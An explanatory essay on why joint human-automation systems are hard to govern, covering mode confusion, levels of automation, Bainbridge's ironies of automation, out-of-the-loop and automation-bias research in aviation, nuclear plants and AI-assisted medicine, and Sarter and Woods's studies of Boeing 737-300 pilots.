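# Why human-automation systems are hard to govern: sources of complexity in joint human and automated operation

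## What is a human-automation system, and when is it complex?

A human-automation system consists of the people, automation and procedures that together carry out a task. Examples include an airliner with its two pilots and their checklists, an infusion pump with the nurse who programs it, and a fleet of robotaxis with the staff who help the cars from a control room. Psychologists and engineers have studied such systems since the mid-twentieth century, at first mostly in aviation and industrial plants. Lawyers began studying them later, partly because it is often hard to tell after an accident whether the machine or the person was at fault.

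*Framing Human-Automation Regulation* (Canellas, Miller and colleagues, 2020), written for a 2017 robotics law conference at Yale, sets out five questions about governing human-automation systems: what makes them complex, how to define and classify them, how much of their workings operators and regulators should be able to see, who is responsible for what they do, and how they fail. Complexity comes first on the list, and it makes sense to start there because a regulator can hardly settle who is responsible for a failure, or what an operator needs to know, without some account of how the person and the machine affect each other.

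### Automation, operator and mode

Automation is a machine or program that carries out all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do. Most modern automation involves a computer, but Janssen, Donker and colleagues point out in *History and future of human-automation interaction* that it doesn't have to.

Cruise control is a familiar example of a human-automation system. The driver chooses a speed and the car adjusts the throttle to hold it. The driver is the operator, the person who runs, supervises or assists the automation during use. In other systems, the operator may be a pilot, a clinician or someone who gives remote assistance, which means responding to an automated vehicle's queries from a distance without driving it.

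A mode is a setting in which the automation follows one set of rules. Janssen and colleagues explain this with two versions of cruise control that many cars offer. Ordinary cruise control holds the car's speed whatever lies ahead, while adaptive cruise control slows the car when it comes up behind slower traffic. The driver may press the same button at the same speed in either case, and the car behaves differently only when there is slower traffic ahead. The driver therefore has to keep track of which mode the car is in and remember what that mode does.

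Mode confusion occurs when the operator believes the automation is in one mode, or expects it to behave as if it were, when it is in another. For example, a driver who thinks adaptive cruise control is on, when the car is in ordinary cruise control, may run into a lorry ahead. Automation surprise is a broader term for any case in which automation behaves differently from what its operator expected, which can also happen because of a malfunction. The operator's expectations come from a mental model, which is their understanding of how the automation behaves and what it will do next.

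In the lorry case, a mechanic and a doctor could examine the car and the driver afterwards and find nothing wrong with either. The fault was a mismatch between the state of the car and what the driver believed. Larger installations have the same difficulty, though it is less obvious. Janssen and colleagues note that some part of a power plant is always under repair or modification, so the same alarm can signal a real problem on one day and an expected condition on another.

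### Why researchers treat person and machine as one system

A driver who switches on cruise control supervises a system that works the pedal for them. This arrangement is called supervisory control, in which a person gives a computer its goals, watches the results and steps in from time to time, while the computer acts directly on the physical process. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, examined it for remotely controlled undersea vehicles, which had to search for objects and recover them with mechanical arms.

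*A framework for describing interaction* (Lundberg and Johansson, 2020) describes three ways automation can stand between the operator and the process. It may only improve the operator's view, for example by highlighting objects in a video picture. It may take a share in decisions and control, so that the operator acts on the process indirectly. Or it may narrow the operator's view and means of control until the operator is out of the loop. Real control rooms contain several automated systems at once, many of them added later, and these systems do not always exchange data with one another. Textbook models tend to assume a single system in one of the three positions.

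In air traffic control, for example, a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft adds a window to the controller's screen showing the time and distance to each conflict. The older information stays where it was, so the controller now has to choose, sometimes in a hurry, which source to rely on.

Early automation researchers mostly studied how to divide work between people and machines. In 1951, the American psychologist Paul Fitts drew up a well-known list of what each does better, and the obvious way to use it is to give each task to whichever is better at it. In 1983, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods argued instead that researchers should study the joint system, because studying its parts in isolation can't explain how it performs. Lundberg and Johansson still accepted this argument almost forty years later.

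The main reason for accepting it is that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) put it in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. Even the decision to use automation depends on both the person and the machine. Hornbæk, in *Introduction to Human-Computer Interaction*, describes an experiment with a simulated crane in which people could go on using the automation or finish the job by hand. Their choice depended on how accurate they believed the automation to be and on how easy the manual work was. An engineer who measured only the automation's true accuracy could not have predicted how often people would use it.

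The joint view leaves the system without an obvious boundary. If a driver and car form one system, the road markings and the engineers who send the car its software updates may belong to it too. The practical solution is to start from the task and include everyone and everything that takes part in it, though two analysts can still reasonably draw the boundary in different places.

### Levels of automation

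Most classifications of these systems use level of automation, which is how much of the task the machine performs. The scale that Sheridan and Verplank introduced has ten levels. In its best-known wording, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 upward the computer acts without asking. It reports afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if its own rules call for it at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

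Further up this scale, therefore, the machine does more and reports less to the operator. Lundberg and Johansson describe the top of the scale as a silent black box. The two changes need not go together, since a highly automated machine can be engineered to report everything it does.

A single number also doesn't show which part of the job the machine does. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. For instance, a cockpit weather radar gathers and displays information, but the pilot chooses the route and makes the turn.

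For cars, the usual scale comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard maintained by the engineering association SAE International and known in the industry as J3016. The scale is based on the "dynamic driving task", the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, and watching for and responding to whatever is on the road.

| Level | What the automation does while it is on | What the person does |
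|---|---|---|
| 0: No Driving Automation | At most warns or intervenes briefly | Drives |
| 1: Driver Assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2: Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, supervises, and takes control at once when necessary |
| 3: Conditional Driving Automation | Performs the whole driving task under certain conditions | Stays ready and takes over on request |
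| 4: High Driving Automation | Performs the whole task under certain conditions and reaches a safe stop without help | Need not take over while it is on |
| 5: Full Driving Automation | Performs the whole task wherever a human driver could | Need not drive at all |

Adaptive cruise control on its own is Level 1. The most important division for the driver is between Levels 2 and 3, because up to Level 2 a person must watch the road the whole time. Level 3 relies instead on takeover, the transfer of control from the automation to the operator, which may be planned or sudden.

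An SAE level describes a feature of a car, but it is easily misread as a grade for the whole car. Canellas and Haga (2020) observe in *Unsafe At Any Level* that manufacturers assign the level according to what they designed a feature to do, and that one car can offer several features at different levels under different conditions. A driver may pass through three levels on the way to work, and each change of level is also a change of mode. SAE describes its scheme as a classification that imposes no requirements, and Sheridan wrote in 2018 that he had never meant his own levels as a prescription for design. The American road safety regulator nevertheless adopted the SAE levels as its standard categories. Canellas and Haga object to this because the levels leave out how driver and machine work together.

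### Complicated systems and complex ones

A system is complex when its behaviour depends so much on interactions among its parts that knowing each part, however well, is not enough to predict the whole. A high level of automation does not make a system complex, and neither does a large number of parts. A mechanical watch has over a hundred parts, but it is complicated rather than complex, because a watchmaker who knows each part can work out what the watch will do. The difference is one of degree. *A taxonomy of interactions* compares three everyday systems that differ in this respect (withdrawing cash from a machine, teaching a university course, and manufacturing) and argues for modelling how much the interactions vary as well as how much the output of each function varies. A cash machine gets much the same few inputs from every customer, whereas a lecturer gets a different class every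 year and changes the lecture in response.

An interaction effect occurs when two factors together produce a result that differs from what their separate effects would predict. Alcohol and sleeping pills each make people drowsy, but together they can stop a person's breathing. Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole system that arises from interactions among its parts and belongs to none of them alone. When each driver on a crowded motorway brakes slightly harder than the driver in front, traffic further back comes to a halt, although there has been no accident and no driver intended to stop.

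The most influential account of complexity in the study of accidents is the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which places technologies on two dimensions. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts can affect one another in unplanned sequences that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly forces changes in others, leaving little time or slack to intervene. The two dimensions are independent. Perrow counted a university as complex but loosely coupled, because a problem in one department can wait a few days. A dam is tightly coupled, though its workings are fairly easy to follow. Nuclear power stations score high on both dimensions. Perrow thought serious accidents were inevitable in such systems, but other researchers dispute this.

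Coupling can change from minute to minute. Lundberg and Johansson give the example of two aircraft that need the same runway and constrain each other until one is out of the way. They also distinguish between the moments at which an operator can perceive what is happening, decide what to do and act. An operator who sets the pace can choose when to do each of these, but when the process sets the pace, a decision that comes a few seconds late may be useless. A driver using ordinary cruise control on an empty road has plenty of time to notice a mistake about which mode it is in, but may have only a second or two in dense traffic. The device is the same in both cases, so its design documents alone cannot show how complex the system will be in use.

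### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows how much an interaction can matter. The figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose that automation fails once in 1,000 tasks, and that an alert person who watches for failures misses 1 in 100 of them. If the person's performance has nothing to do with the machine's, the two rates multiply:

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

One failure in 100,000 tasks gets past both. Now suppose that long hours of monitoring reliable automation dull the person's attention, or bring on automation bias, the tendency to accept what automation says or does without enough checking. The person misses half of the failures:

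1/1,000 × 1/2 = 1/2,000

That is fifty times as many failures as in the first calculation, though the machine is just as reliable. The person still helps, but prevents only half of the failures rather than 99 per cent.

Suppose the newer machine replaced an older one that failed once in 100 tasks, often enough to keep its operator alert. If the operator again missed 1 in 100 failures, one failure in every 10,000 tasks went uncaught. The newer machine fails a tenth as often, but if attention lapses as above, five times as many failures go uncaught. In general, the rate of uncaught failures is *p* × *m*, where *p* is the machine's failure rate and *m* is the share of failures that the person misses. The independence assumption treats *m* as fixed. If *m* rises as *p* falls, the person's extra misses can partly offset the machine's improvement, or even outweigh it.

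Independence can also break down when machine and person share a weakness. Thick fog may defeat a car's camera and its driver's eyes together, so the driver is least able to help when help is most needed. Experiments are needed to determine how much people's attention declines when automation is reliable. But two teams could correctly measure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 and still, by assuming independence, misjudge the safety of the whole system by a factor of fifty.

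### Regulation, certification and human oversight

Public authorities can control such systems in several ways. Regulation, the broadest, consists of the rules that public bodies set for a system and its users, and the enforcement of those rules. It includes vehicle standards and driving licences, and continues for as long as the system is in use. Certification is an authority's formal finding, before use, that a design meets its safety requirements. A new type of airliner needs certification before it can carry passengers. Human oversight is a legal or organisational duty for a person to watch an automated system and be able to correct or stop it. The overseer may be the operator, such as a driver who must supervise a Level 2 car, or someone else, such as a senior doctor who reviews a diagnostic program's recommendations.

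Law has often regulated machines through product rules and their users separately, through licensing or professional rules. *Humans in the Loop (2023)*, a law review article, proposes regulating the two together as a hybrid system, and cites railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as fields that already do this successfully. Its lessons for lawmakers cover the technology, the operator and the organisation around the operator.

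The three tools also depend on one another. An authority may certify a design as safe on condition that a person oversees it, and that judgment then depends on an estimate, stated or not, of how many failures the person will catch. If the estimate comes from a short trial with alert people, like the 1 in 100 in the example, operators who later spend whole shifts with the system may do much worse.

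## What does automation do to the people who supervise it?

Automation changes people's work as well as reducing it. An operator who used to adjust valves by hand now watches a computer adjust them, and steps in when the computer can't handle a situation. The new job can be harder than the old one because it calls for skills the operator no longer practises.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) made the classic case that automating a plant can enlarge the problems of its human operators instead of removing them. Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London who studied process industries, and by an irony she meant a result directly opposite to what one would expect. Strauch (2017), in a tribute also called *Ironies of Automation*, found some 1,800 works that cited her article and judged that the problems it raised were still unsolved.

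### Bainbridge's argument

Designers who consider operators unreliable will want to remove them from the system, but can automate only the tasks they know how to automate. Operators keep the rest. These leftover tasks may have little in common except that designers couldn't automate them, and designers may not have thought much about helping anyone do them. They mostly consist of monitoring the automation and, when it goes wrong, either taking over or calling someone more experienced.

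Operators need manual skill to take over from automation. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments. Novices overcorrect, so the output swings above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the finer judgment of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the process like a novice. They will also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Operators usually take over because something is already wrong, so takeover is likely to demand more skill than ordinary manual control did.

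Diagnosing a fault requires knowing how the process behaves. People find this knowledge harder to recall the less they use it, and Bainbridge thought they could acquire it only by acting on a process and seeing what happened, so classroom teaching without practice would not be enough. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

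Someone controlling a plant keeps a running picture of it in their head, made up more of predictions and decisions than of raw readings. Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs time to build this picture, and operators of manual plants might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes early to do so. A supervisor who has to respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have that time, so their first decisions rest on very little information.

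Monitoring an automated process is harder than it looks. Bainbridge concluded from Norman Mackworth's research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, that even a highly motivated person cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice if an alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a written log doesn't help much, because people can copy down a number without taking it in. Good automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control.

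A person asked to check a computer's decisions also faces what Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The plant's owners installed the computer because it decides faster than the operator, weighs more factors and applies its criteria more precisely. The operator therefore can't check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. If the owners bought the computer because human judgment was not good enough for these decisions, that judgment is also a poor way to check them.

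She also knew of a plant whose managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Operators who keep their skills know that they can take over if they have to. Without that confidence, the job is boring and carries heavy responsibility, and gives people no chance to develop the abilities that the responsibility requires.

Her remedies included a short period of hands-on control in every shift, practice on simulators, and automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. She thought failures that develop within seconds required a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one, and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Practice is expensive, and she suspected that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, might need the greatest investment in training.

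Some of these steps are stronger than others. Bainbridge overstated the limits of vigilance: Mackworth's observers detected fewer signals after the first half-hour, but they still detected most of them. Her point about checking applies best when the person and the computer have the same data. A pilot who looks out of the window may have information the autopilot lacks, and can reject a bad result without being able to reproduce the calculation behind it. But however good the computer is, operators still lose skills they don't use and still need time to work out what the process is doing.

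### Why a machine is not a substitute for a worker

Dekker and Woods (2002) argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* that automation transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) Fitts's list of what people and machines each do better can lead designers to assume that they can hand a task to a machine without changing the rest of the work. Dekker and Woods reject this idea of substitution and argue that a tally of who does what leaves out the most important effects. They would rather ask how to make people and machines get along together.

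*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) argues that substitution works only when the parts do not interact and wear is slight. One light bulb can replace another because the lamp does not change its behaviour in response, whereas people do. The paper gives the example of an operating theatre that acquired new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery. Before each operation, technicians had to plug in the cables, label each channel, set the pressure sensors to zero and rearrange the screen so that the anaesthetists could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. The staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although somebody had to rebuild it every time. A list of tasks would have included the machine's measurement of blood pressure but left out this extra work.

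This objection is to a design method and doesn't show that automation makes work worse on balance. Designers still have to decide who does what. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) accepts that the strengths of people and machines matter, but argues that their ability to do a task varies with circumstances nobody can fully predict. People and machines may therefore need to hand some tasks back and forth during the work, which a fixed list doesn't allow.

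### Experiments on operators out of the loop

Researchers test such claims by giving people different amounts of automation, letting it fail and comparing how well they cope. Strauch describes an early experiment by Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel, in which operators who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than operators who monitored an automated version.

Endsley and Kiris, in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), studied why people are slow to make decisions after automation fails. They gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies a specialist's rules, and varied how much control the person kept. When the program failed and participants had to decide for themselves, slow decisions went together with low situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely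 to happen next. People who kept an intermediate amount of control did better than those under full automation. The most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, since people take in less about a situation when they receive a decision than when they make it.

People monitor automation less closely after it has worked well for a long time, a tendency researchers call complacency. It is closely related to automation bias, in which operators miss a problem because the automation gave no warning, or follow its wrong advice.

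In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe the overall pattern as a "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. They predict that more automation improves performance and lightens workload while it works, but makes performance worse when the automation fails. Some of them had tested this prediction in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, where a higher degree meant a higher level, help at a later stage of the task, or both.

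For each experiment, the meta-analysis ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two rankings agreed. Tau is +1 when every increase in automation goes with a higher result and −1 when every increase goes with a lower one.

| Result | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
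| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by the operator | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

As automation increased, performance tended to improve in normal use and worsen after a breakdown. Endsley and Kiris's experiment was among the more extreme, at −0.84 for both awareness and performance after failure. The trade-off was sharpest in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action, with +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after failure. Operators who still chose the action themselves apparently understood the situation well enough to carry on when the automation failed.

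These figures show the direction of the effect but not its size. Kendall's tau uses only the order of the results, so an experiment in which operators were slightly slower after a failure could count as much as one in which they lost control completely. The −0.90 also comes from very few experiments, because not all six measured performance after a failure. In the full set, nine experiments measured it, of which five found a decline with more automation and three found no effect. Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts.

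### Does the trade-off appear in realistic work?

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction on professionals. Eight licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. A computerised aid helped them follow the steps, and each crew worked manually and with three degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose as automation increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Workload did not fall as predicted, and the crews handled failures no worse. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

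Real control rooms might differ from the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning had argued earlier that the usual models describe how a person processes information, whereas the outcome in a complex system probably also depends on teamwork and trust. Unlike a student alone at a screen, a crew member who loses track can ask a colleague.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested the effect. The failure was in a valve in the plant's pressure relief system, not in the procedure aid, and an aid built to help crews manage faults might well improve their response to one. They also objected to the measure of awareness, which asked operators to rate how important various plant readings were. An operator may know that the position of a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. With only eight crews, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in how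 they handled failures. It did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between normal and failed conditions. When the researchers asked operators directly about being out of the loop, the operators' answers did follow the predicted pattern.

The reply is convincing about awareness and the small number of crews. Its point about the valve is sound but narrower than it seems. The experiment gives some reason to think that more automation does no harm when the plant has a fault but the automation works normally, which is an important kind of emergency. But the experiment can't show what crews do when the aid recommends a wrong step. The fault was also similar in all four scenarios, so the crews had reason to expect it after the first. Wickens and colleagues themselves regard the effect in real workplaces as an open question.

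Accident records give the prediction some support. About 58 per cent of the 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents that Valerie Gawron listed in 2019 involved poor situation awareness or a crew out of the loop. The list leaves out flights on which pilots took over without difficulty, so it can't show how often the problem occurs. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier experiments that disagree on whether drivers look away from the road much more with the automation on.

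Differences in workload may explain part of the disagreement. Bainbridge cites experiments by Arye Ephrath and Laurence Young in which people did better by hand when they had only one thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another experiment, computer help made performance worse because the operators kept making the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Automation is therefore most likely to help people who have too much to do, as long as supervising it doesn't take up the time it saves.

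### Evidence from AI in medicine

Medicine has become a good place to study these effects because hospitals can compare the same doctors with and without AI. In colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious areas on the screen. Hassan and colleagues (2023), in *Real-Time Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Neoplasia During Colonoscopy*, combined 21 randomised trials and found that joint performance clearly improved while the software was working, with doctors detecting at least one adenoma in 44.0 per cent of patients when they used it and 35.9 per cent when they did not.

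Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software at the end of 2021 but continued to do some colonoscopies without it. They compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with those from the three months after. Detection fell from 28.4 per cent of patients (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

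This looks like what Bainbridge predicted, but the study could not establish the cause. It was observational, and the doctors were busier in the second period, when the centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies, up from 795. Even with the software on, detection in that period was only about 25 per cent, lower than unaided detection had been earlier. A change in the patients or the pace of work could therefore explain some of the decline. Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill, and they may instead have searched less actively once they were used to the software's prompts. Either lost skill or less active searching would matter to a patient examined when the software is unavailable.

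Language models make automation bias harder to avoid, since they give reasons for their answers that can sound convincing even when the answer is wrong. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and access to advice from ChatGPT. One group received only correct advice, and the researchers planted errors in three of the six cases for the other. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9 per cent in the first group and 73.3 per cent in the second. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, which evidently did not protect them. The trial shows that doctors follow bad advice, but it does not show that AI left them worse off overall, because no group worked without AI and errors in half of all cases are far more than a doctor would normally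 meet.

A different division of work gave better results in Kenya. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a language model that reviewed their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. These clinicians made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. The study did not find a significant difference in patient outcomes, and OpenAI, whose model the tool used, took part in the research. The arrangement avoids much of the problem Bainbridge described, because clinicians keep practising their skills by examining patients and making the decisions, while the machine does the monitoring, which people do badly over long periods.

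*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations did worse on decisions, such as judging whether an image is genuine, than on tasks that involved creating something, such as text.

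The effect of combining them also depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. Adding the AI tended to help when people were better, but adding a person to a stronger AI tended to make performance worse, presumably because people overruled correct advice as well as incorrect advice. AI has improved a great deal since mid-2023, so it is now the stronger of the two on more tasks. The experiments don't rule out that a person could help a stronger AI, since few gave people a good way to tell when the AI was wrong, and an average over many tasks is weak evidence about rare errors with grave consequences. But they are evidence against the assumption that a competent person and a competent machine must do better together than either does alone.

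### An operator's reliability is not a constant

The research suggests that *m*, the share of the machine's failures that the operator misses, rises as the machine becomes more reliable. It also depends on how much of the decision the machine makes and how long ago the operator last did the task unaided. A safety assessor can easily overlook this by treating the operator as a component with a known error rate, and so assuming that *m* is fixed.

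The timing of a test can therefore change its result, since operators in their first month with a new system still have their manual skills and have not yet learned to rely on it. A software update can change *m* immediately if it removes the errors operators have learned to catch and introduces others they have never seen. The operator's licence and the machine's certificate would both remain valid, but the estimate of *m* that connects them would be out of date.

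Regulators can have operators' performance measured again at intervals and after every substantial change to the machine. A hospital could track how many adenomas its doctors find with the software off. A power company could test its crews on simulated failures of both the valves and the procedure aid. Such tests matter most for the most reliable systems, where real failures are too rare to show whether operators can still handle them.

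## How does mode confusion happen?

An airliner's autopilot can descend in several ways. It can follow a path calculated in advance, descend at a fixed rate, descend at a fixed angle, or hold the aircraft's speed and let the rate of descent vary. Each mode suits some situations better than the others, but every extra mode gives pilots more to keep track of.

The classic evidence on how mode confusion happens comes from Sarter and Woods's *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), which combines a survey, observations of training and a simulator experiment, all with Boeing 737-300 pilots.

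### How an operator loses track

On a simple device, the mode changes only when the user changes it. Someone who forgets that a word processor is set to overwrite will type over a sentence, see the damage and undo it. Sarter and Woods argued that cockpit automation no longer works this way, because an autopilot also changes mode without a command from the pilot. A pilot can therefore be wrong about the mode without having done anything. Some automatic changes are routine, as when an autopilot climbing to 10,000 feet switches to another mode as it levels off, and then to one that holds the altitude. Others protect the aircraft. If a pilot selects a climb so steep that the speed falls too far, the 737-300's autopilot abandons the selected rate and changes to a mode that keeps the speed safe.

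The same control can also have different effects at different times. In the Airbus A320 of that period, dialling in a lower altitude normally just set a target. But if the autopilot was already levelling off, within 200 feet of the altitude chosen earlier, the same action also put the aircraft into "open descent". In this mode the engines idle, and the aircraft descends as steeply as it must to keep its speed. Sarter and Woods thought this had contributed to the crash of an A320 at Bangalore in 1990. By their account, the crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact. Engineers can find some problems of this kind by analysing a design mathematically.

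The cockpit shows which mode is on, usually as a few letters on the pilot's main display. Pilots look at the letters when they expect a change but have little reason to otherwise, so using the display well depends on a good mental model of the automation. A good mental model in turn depends on feedback, because pilots correct their models by seeing what the automation does. When feedback is weak, the errors remain.

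### Wrong about the mode, or wrong about what it does

A driver who mistakes ordinary cruise control for adaptive cruise control is wrong about the mode. Another driver may know that adaptive cruise control is on but believe that it will always brake for a stationary car, which many systems will not do at high speed. This driver has a gap in their mental model that can lead to automation surprise, but strictly speaking, it is not mode confusion.

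The two mistakes need different remedies. A larger or brighter mode display could help the driver who has lost track of the mode, but not the one who misunderstands it. Each mistake also makes the other more likely. For example, a pilot who doesn't know that a mode ends by itself at a certain point will soon be wrong about which mode is on.

Even experienced pilots often seem to misunderstand their automation. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave 202 airline pilots written accounts of automation that had worked properly but surprised its crew, and asked them to explain its behaviour. When the autopilot turned too late and flew through the radio beam that marks the line of the runway, a mistake pilots can also make when flying by hand, 83 per cent gave only sound explanations. About half could explain why an autopilot kept climbing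 after the crew had selected a lower altitude. It had already begun to level off at the old one. Only 21 per cent could explain why an aircraft on a computer-calculated descent had missed its altitude limits.

Neither years of flying nor experience with automation predicted which pilots would do well. Some of the events may not have applied to the aircraft a pilot was flying at the time, which could explain some of the poor performance. Even so, captains with an average of nearly 11,000 flying hours did no better than first officers with about 2,400, which suggests that experience does not reliably fill these gaps.

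### What pilots found surprising

Sarter and Woods sent their survey to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. They asked the pilots to describe times when the flight management system had surprised them, and any of its modes that they did not understand. The flight management system is the computer that stores the planned route and can steer the aircraft along it. Pilots program the route using a keyboard with a small screen, and make immediate changes using a panel of knobs and buttons.

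| Class of problem | Reports | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Entering data | 54 | The computer rejected an entry in a format that another version accepted |
| Calculated descent path | 38 | The pilot could not predict when or how steeply the aircraft would descend |
| Uncommanded mode changes | 28 | The autopilot abandoned the selected rate of climb or descent to protect the speed |
| Rarely used features | 14 | The pilot did not understand the function for arriving at a set time |
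| Active targets | 10 | The pilot lost track of which of two entered values the autopilot was following |
| Choice of method | 10 | The pilot had too many ways to do the same task |
| Linked entries | 9 | A new cruising speed did not carry over to the descent |

In one case, the automation followed its rules throughout, but the crew had not updated the cruising altitude in the computer. They had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet but leveled off at 29,000 on instructions from air traffic control. When they reached the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. After the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a dive at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its calculated path, and the aircraft accelerated to its speed limit.

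The data-entry problems arose largely because the airline was using three slightly different versions of the software at once. A pilot told to cross a certain point at a certain altitude might type the instruction in the format that had worked on the previous aircraft and get only the message "Invalid Entry". This tended to happen when time was short, and in some cases it contributed to aircraft straying from their assigned altitude. Each version may have been usable by itself, so an authority that approved them one at a time could have missed the problem, which came from pilots having to switch between them.

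Only 15 per cent of the pilots replied, and those with a bad experience to describe may have been more likely to reply. The table counts descriptions, so it is more useful as a catalogue of what can go wrong than as a measure of how often each problem occurred per flight. Sarter and Woods found support for the catalogue when they watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300. Late in their training, the crews had much the same difficulties.

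### The simulator experiment

For the experiment, Sarter and Woods designed a one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco around the problems they had collected. Twenty pilots flew it, one at a time, in a training simulator. Fourteen had airline experience on the 737-300 and six were about to finish their training on it. An instructor played both the other pilot and the air traffic controller. The researchers introduced some failures during the flight and asked the pilots what they expected the automation to do or how they would handle an event.

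The pilots handled routine tasks well. Fewer than six had any trouble changing the route, entering a holding pattern or setting up an approach. They did much worse when the researchers asked, just before take-off, how they would abort it at 40 knots with the autothrottle on.

The autothrottle controls engine power. Below 64 knots, it drives the thrust levers forward to take-off power, and does so again if the pilot pulls them back. Above that speed, it leaves the levers where the pilot puts them. So at 40 knots, the pilot has to disconnect it to keep the levers back. Sixteen of the 20 described pulling back the levers, reversing the engines' thrust and braking, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. When the researchers asked about it directly, three realised what they had missed, and two were unsure and suggested holding the levers back by hand. Of the four who had included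 the step, one thought it was standard procedure and didn't know what it was for.

In approach mode, the autopilot follows two radio beams down to the runway. The researchers also asked the pilots how they would leave this mode after the autopilot had captured both beams, if a controller told them to turn and change altitude because of other traffic. There were three ways to do it. Three pilots knew all of them and three knew two. Seven suggested some methods that would work and some that wouldn't, and the other seven knew none. Six pilots thought they could cancel the mode by pressing its button again. In an emergency, a pilot might not have time to try one method after another.

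Sarter and Woods later switched off the signal for the glide path, the slope that leads down to the runway, and the symbols that depended on it vanished from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at that display. The researchers did not time the delays precisely. They concluded that the disappearance of a symbol is a poor warning.

### Why routine flying hid these gaps

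Pilots can do their job well with only a few of the available modes. When the programmed modes became confusing or time was short, pilots in the survey and training sessions tended to switch to the simpler panel of knobs and buttons. This was sensible, but it meant they seldom used the modes they misunderstood. Situations that would have exposed a misunderstanding, such as an aborted take-off at low speed, were also rare. After the experiment, one pilot said, "I never knew that I did not know this."

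The test at the end of their training would not necessarily have revealed the problem either. Pilots moving to the 737-300 had to show in a four-hour simulator check that they could operate the automation, with tasks that included entering a flight plan, flying a holding pattern and installing an approach. The pilots in the experiment did well on much the same tasks. Airline experience made a large difference on only three of the experiment's tasks. A pilot could therefore pass the check, fly for years without trouble and still not know how the autothrottle behaved at 40 knots.

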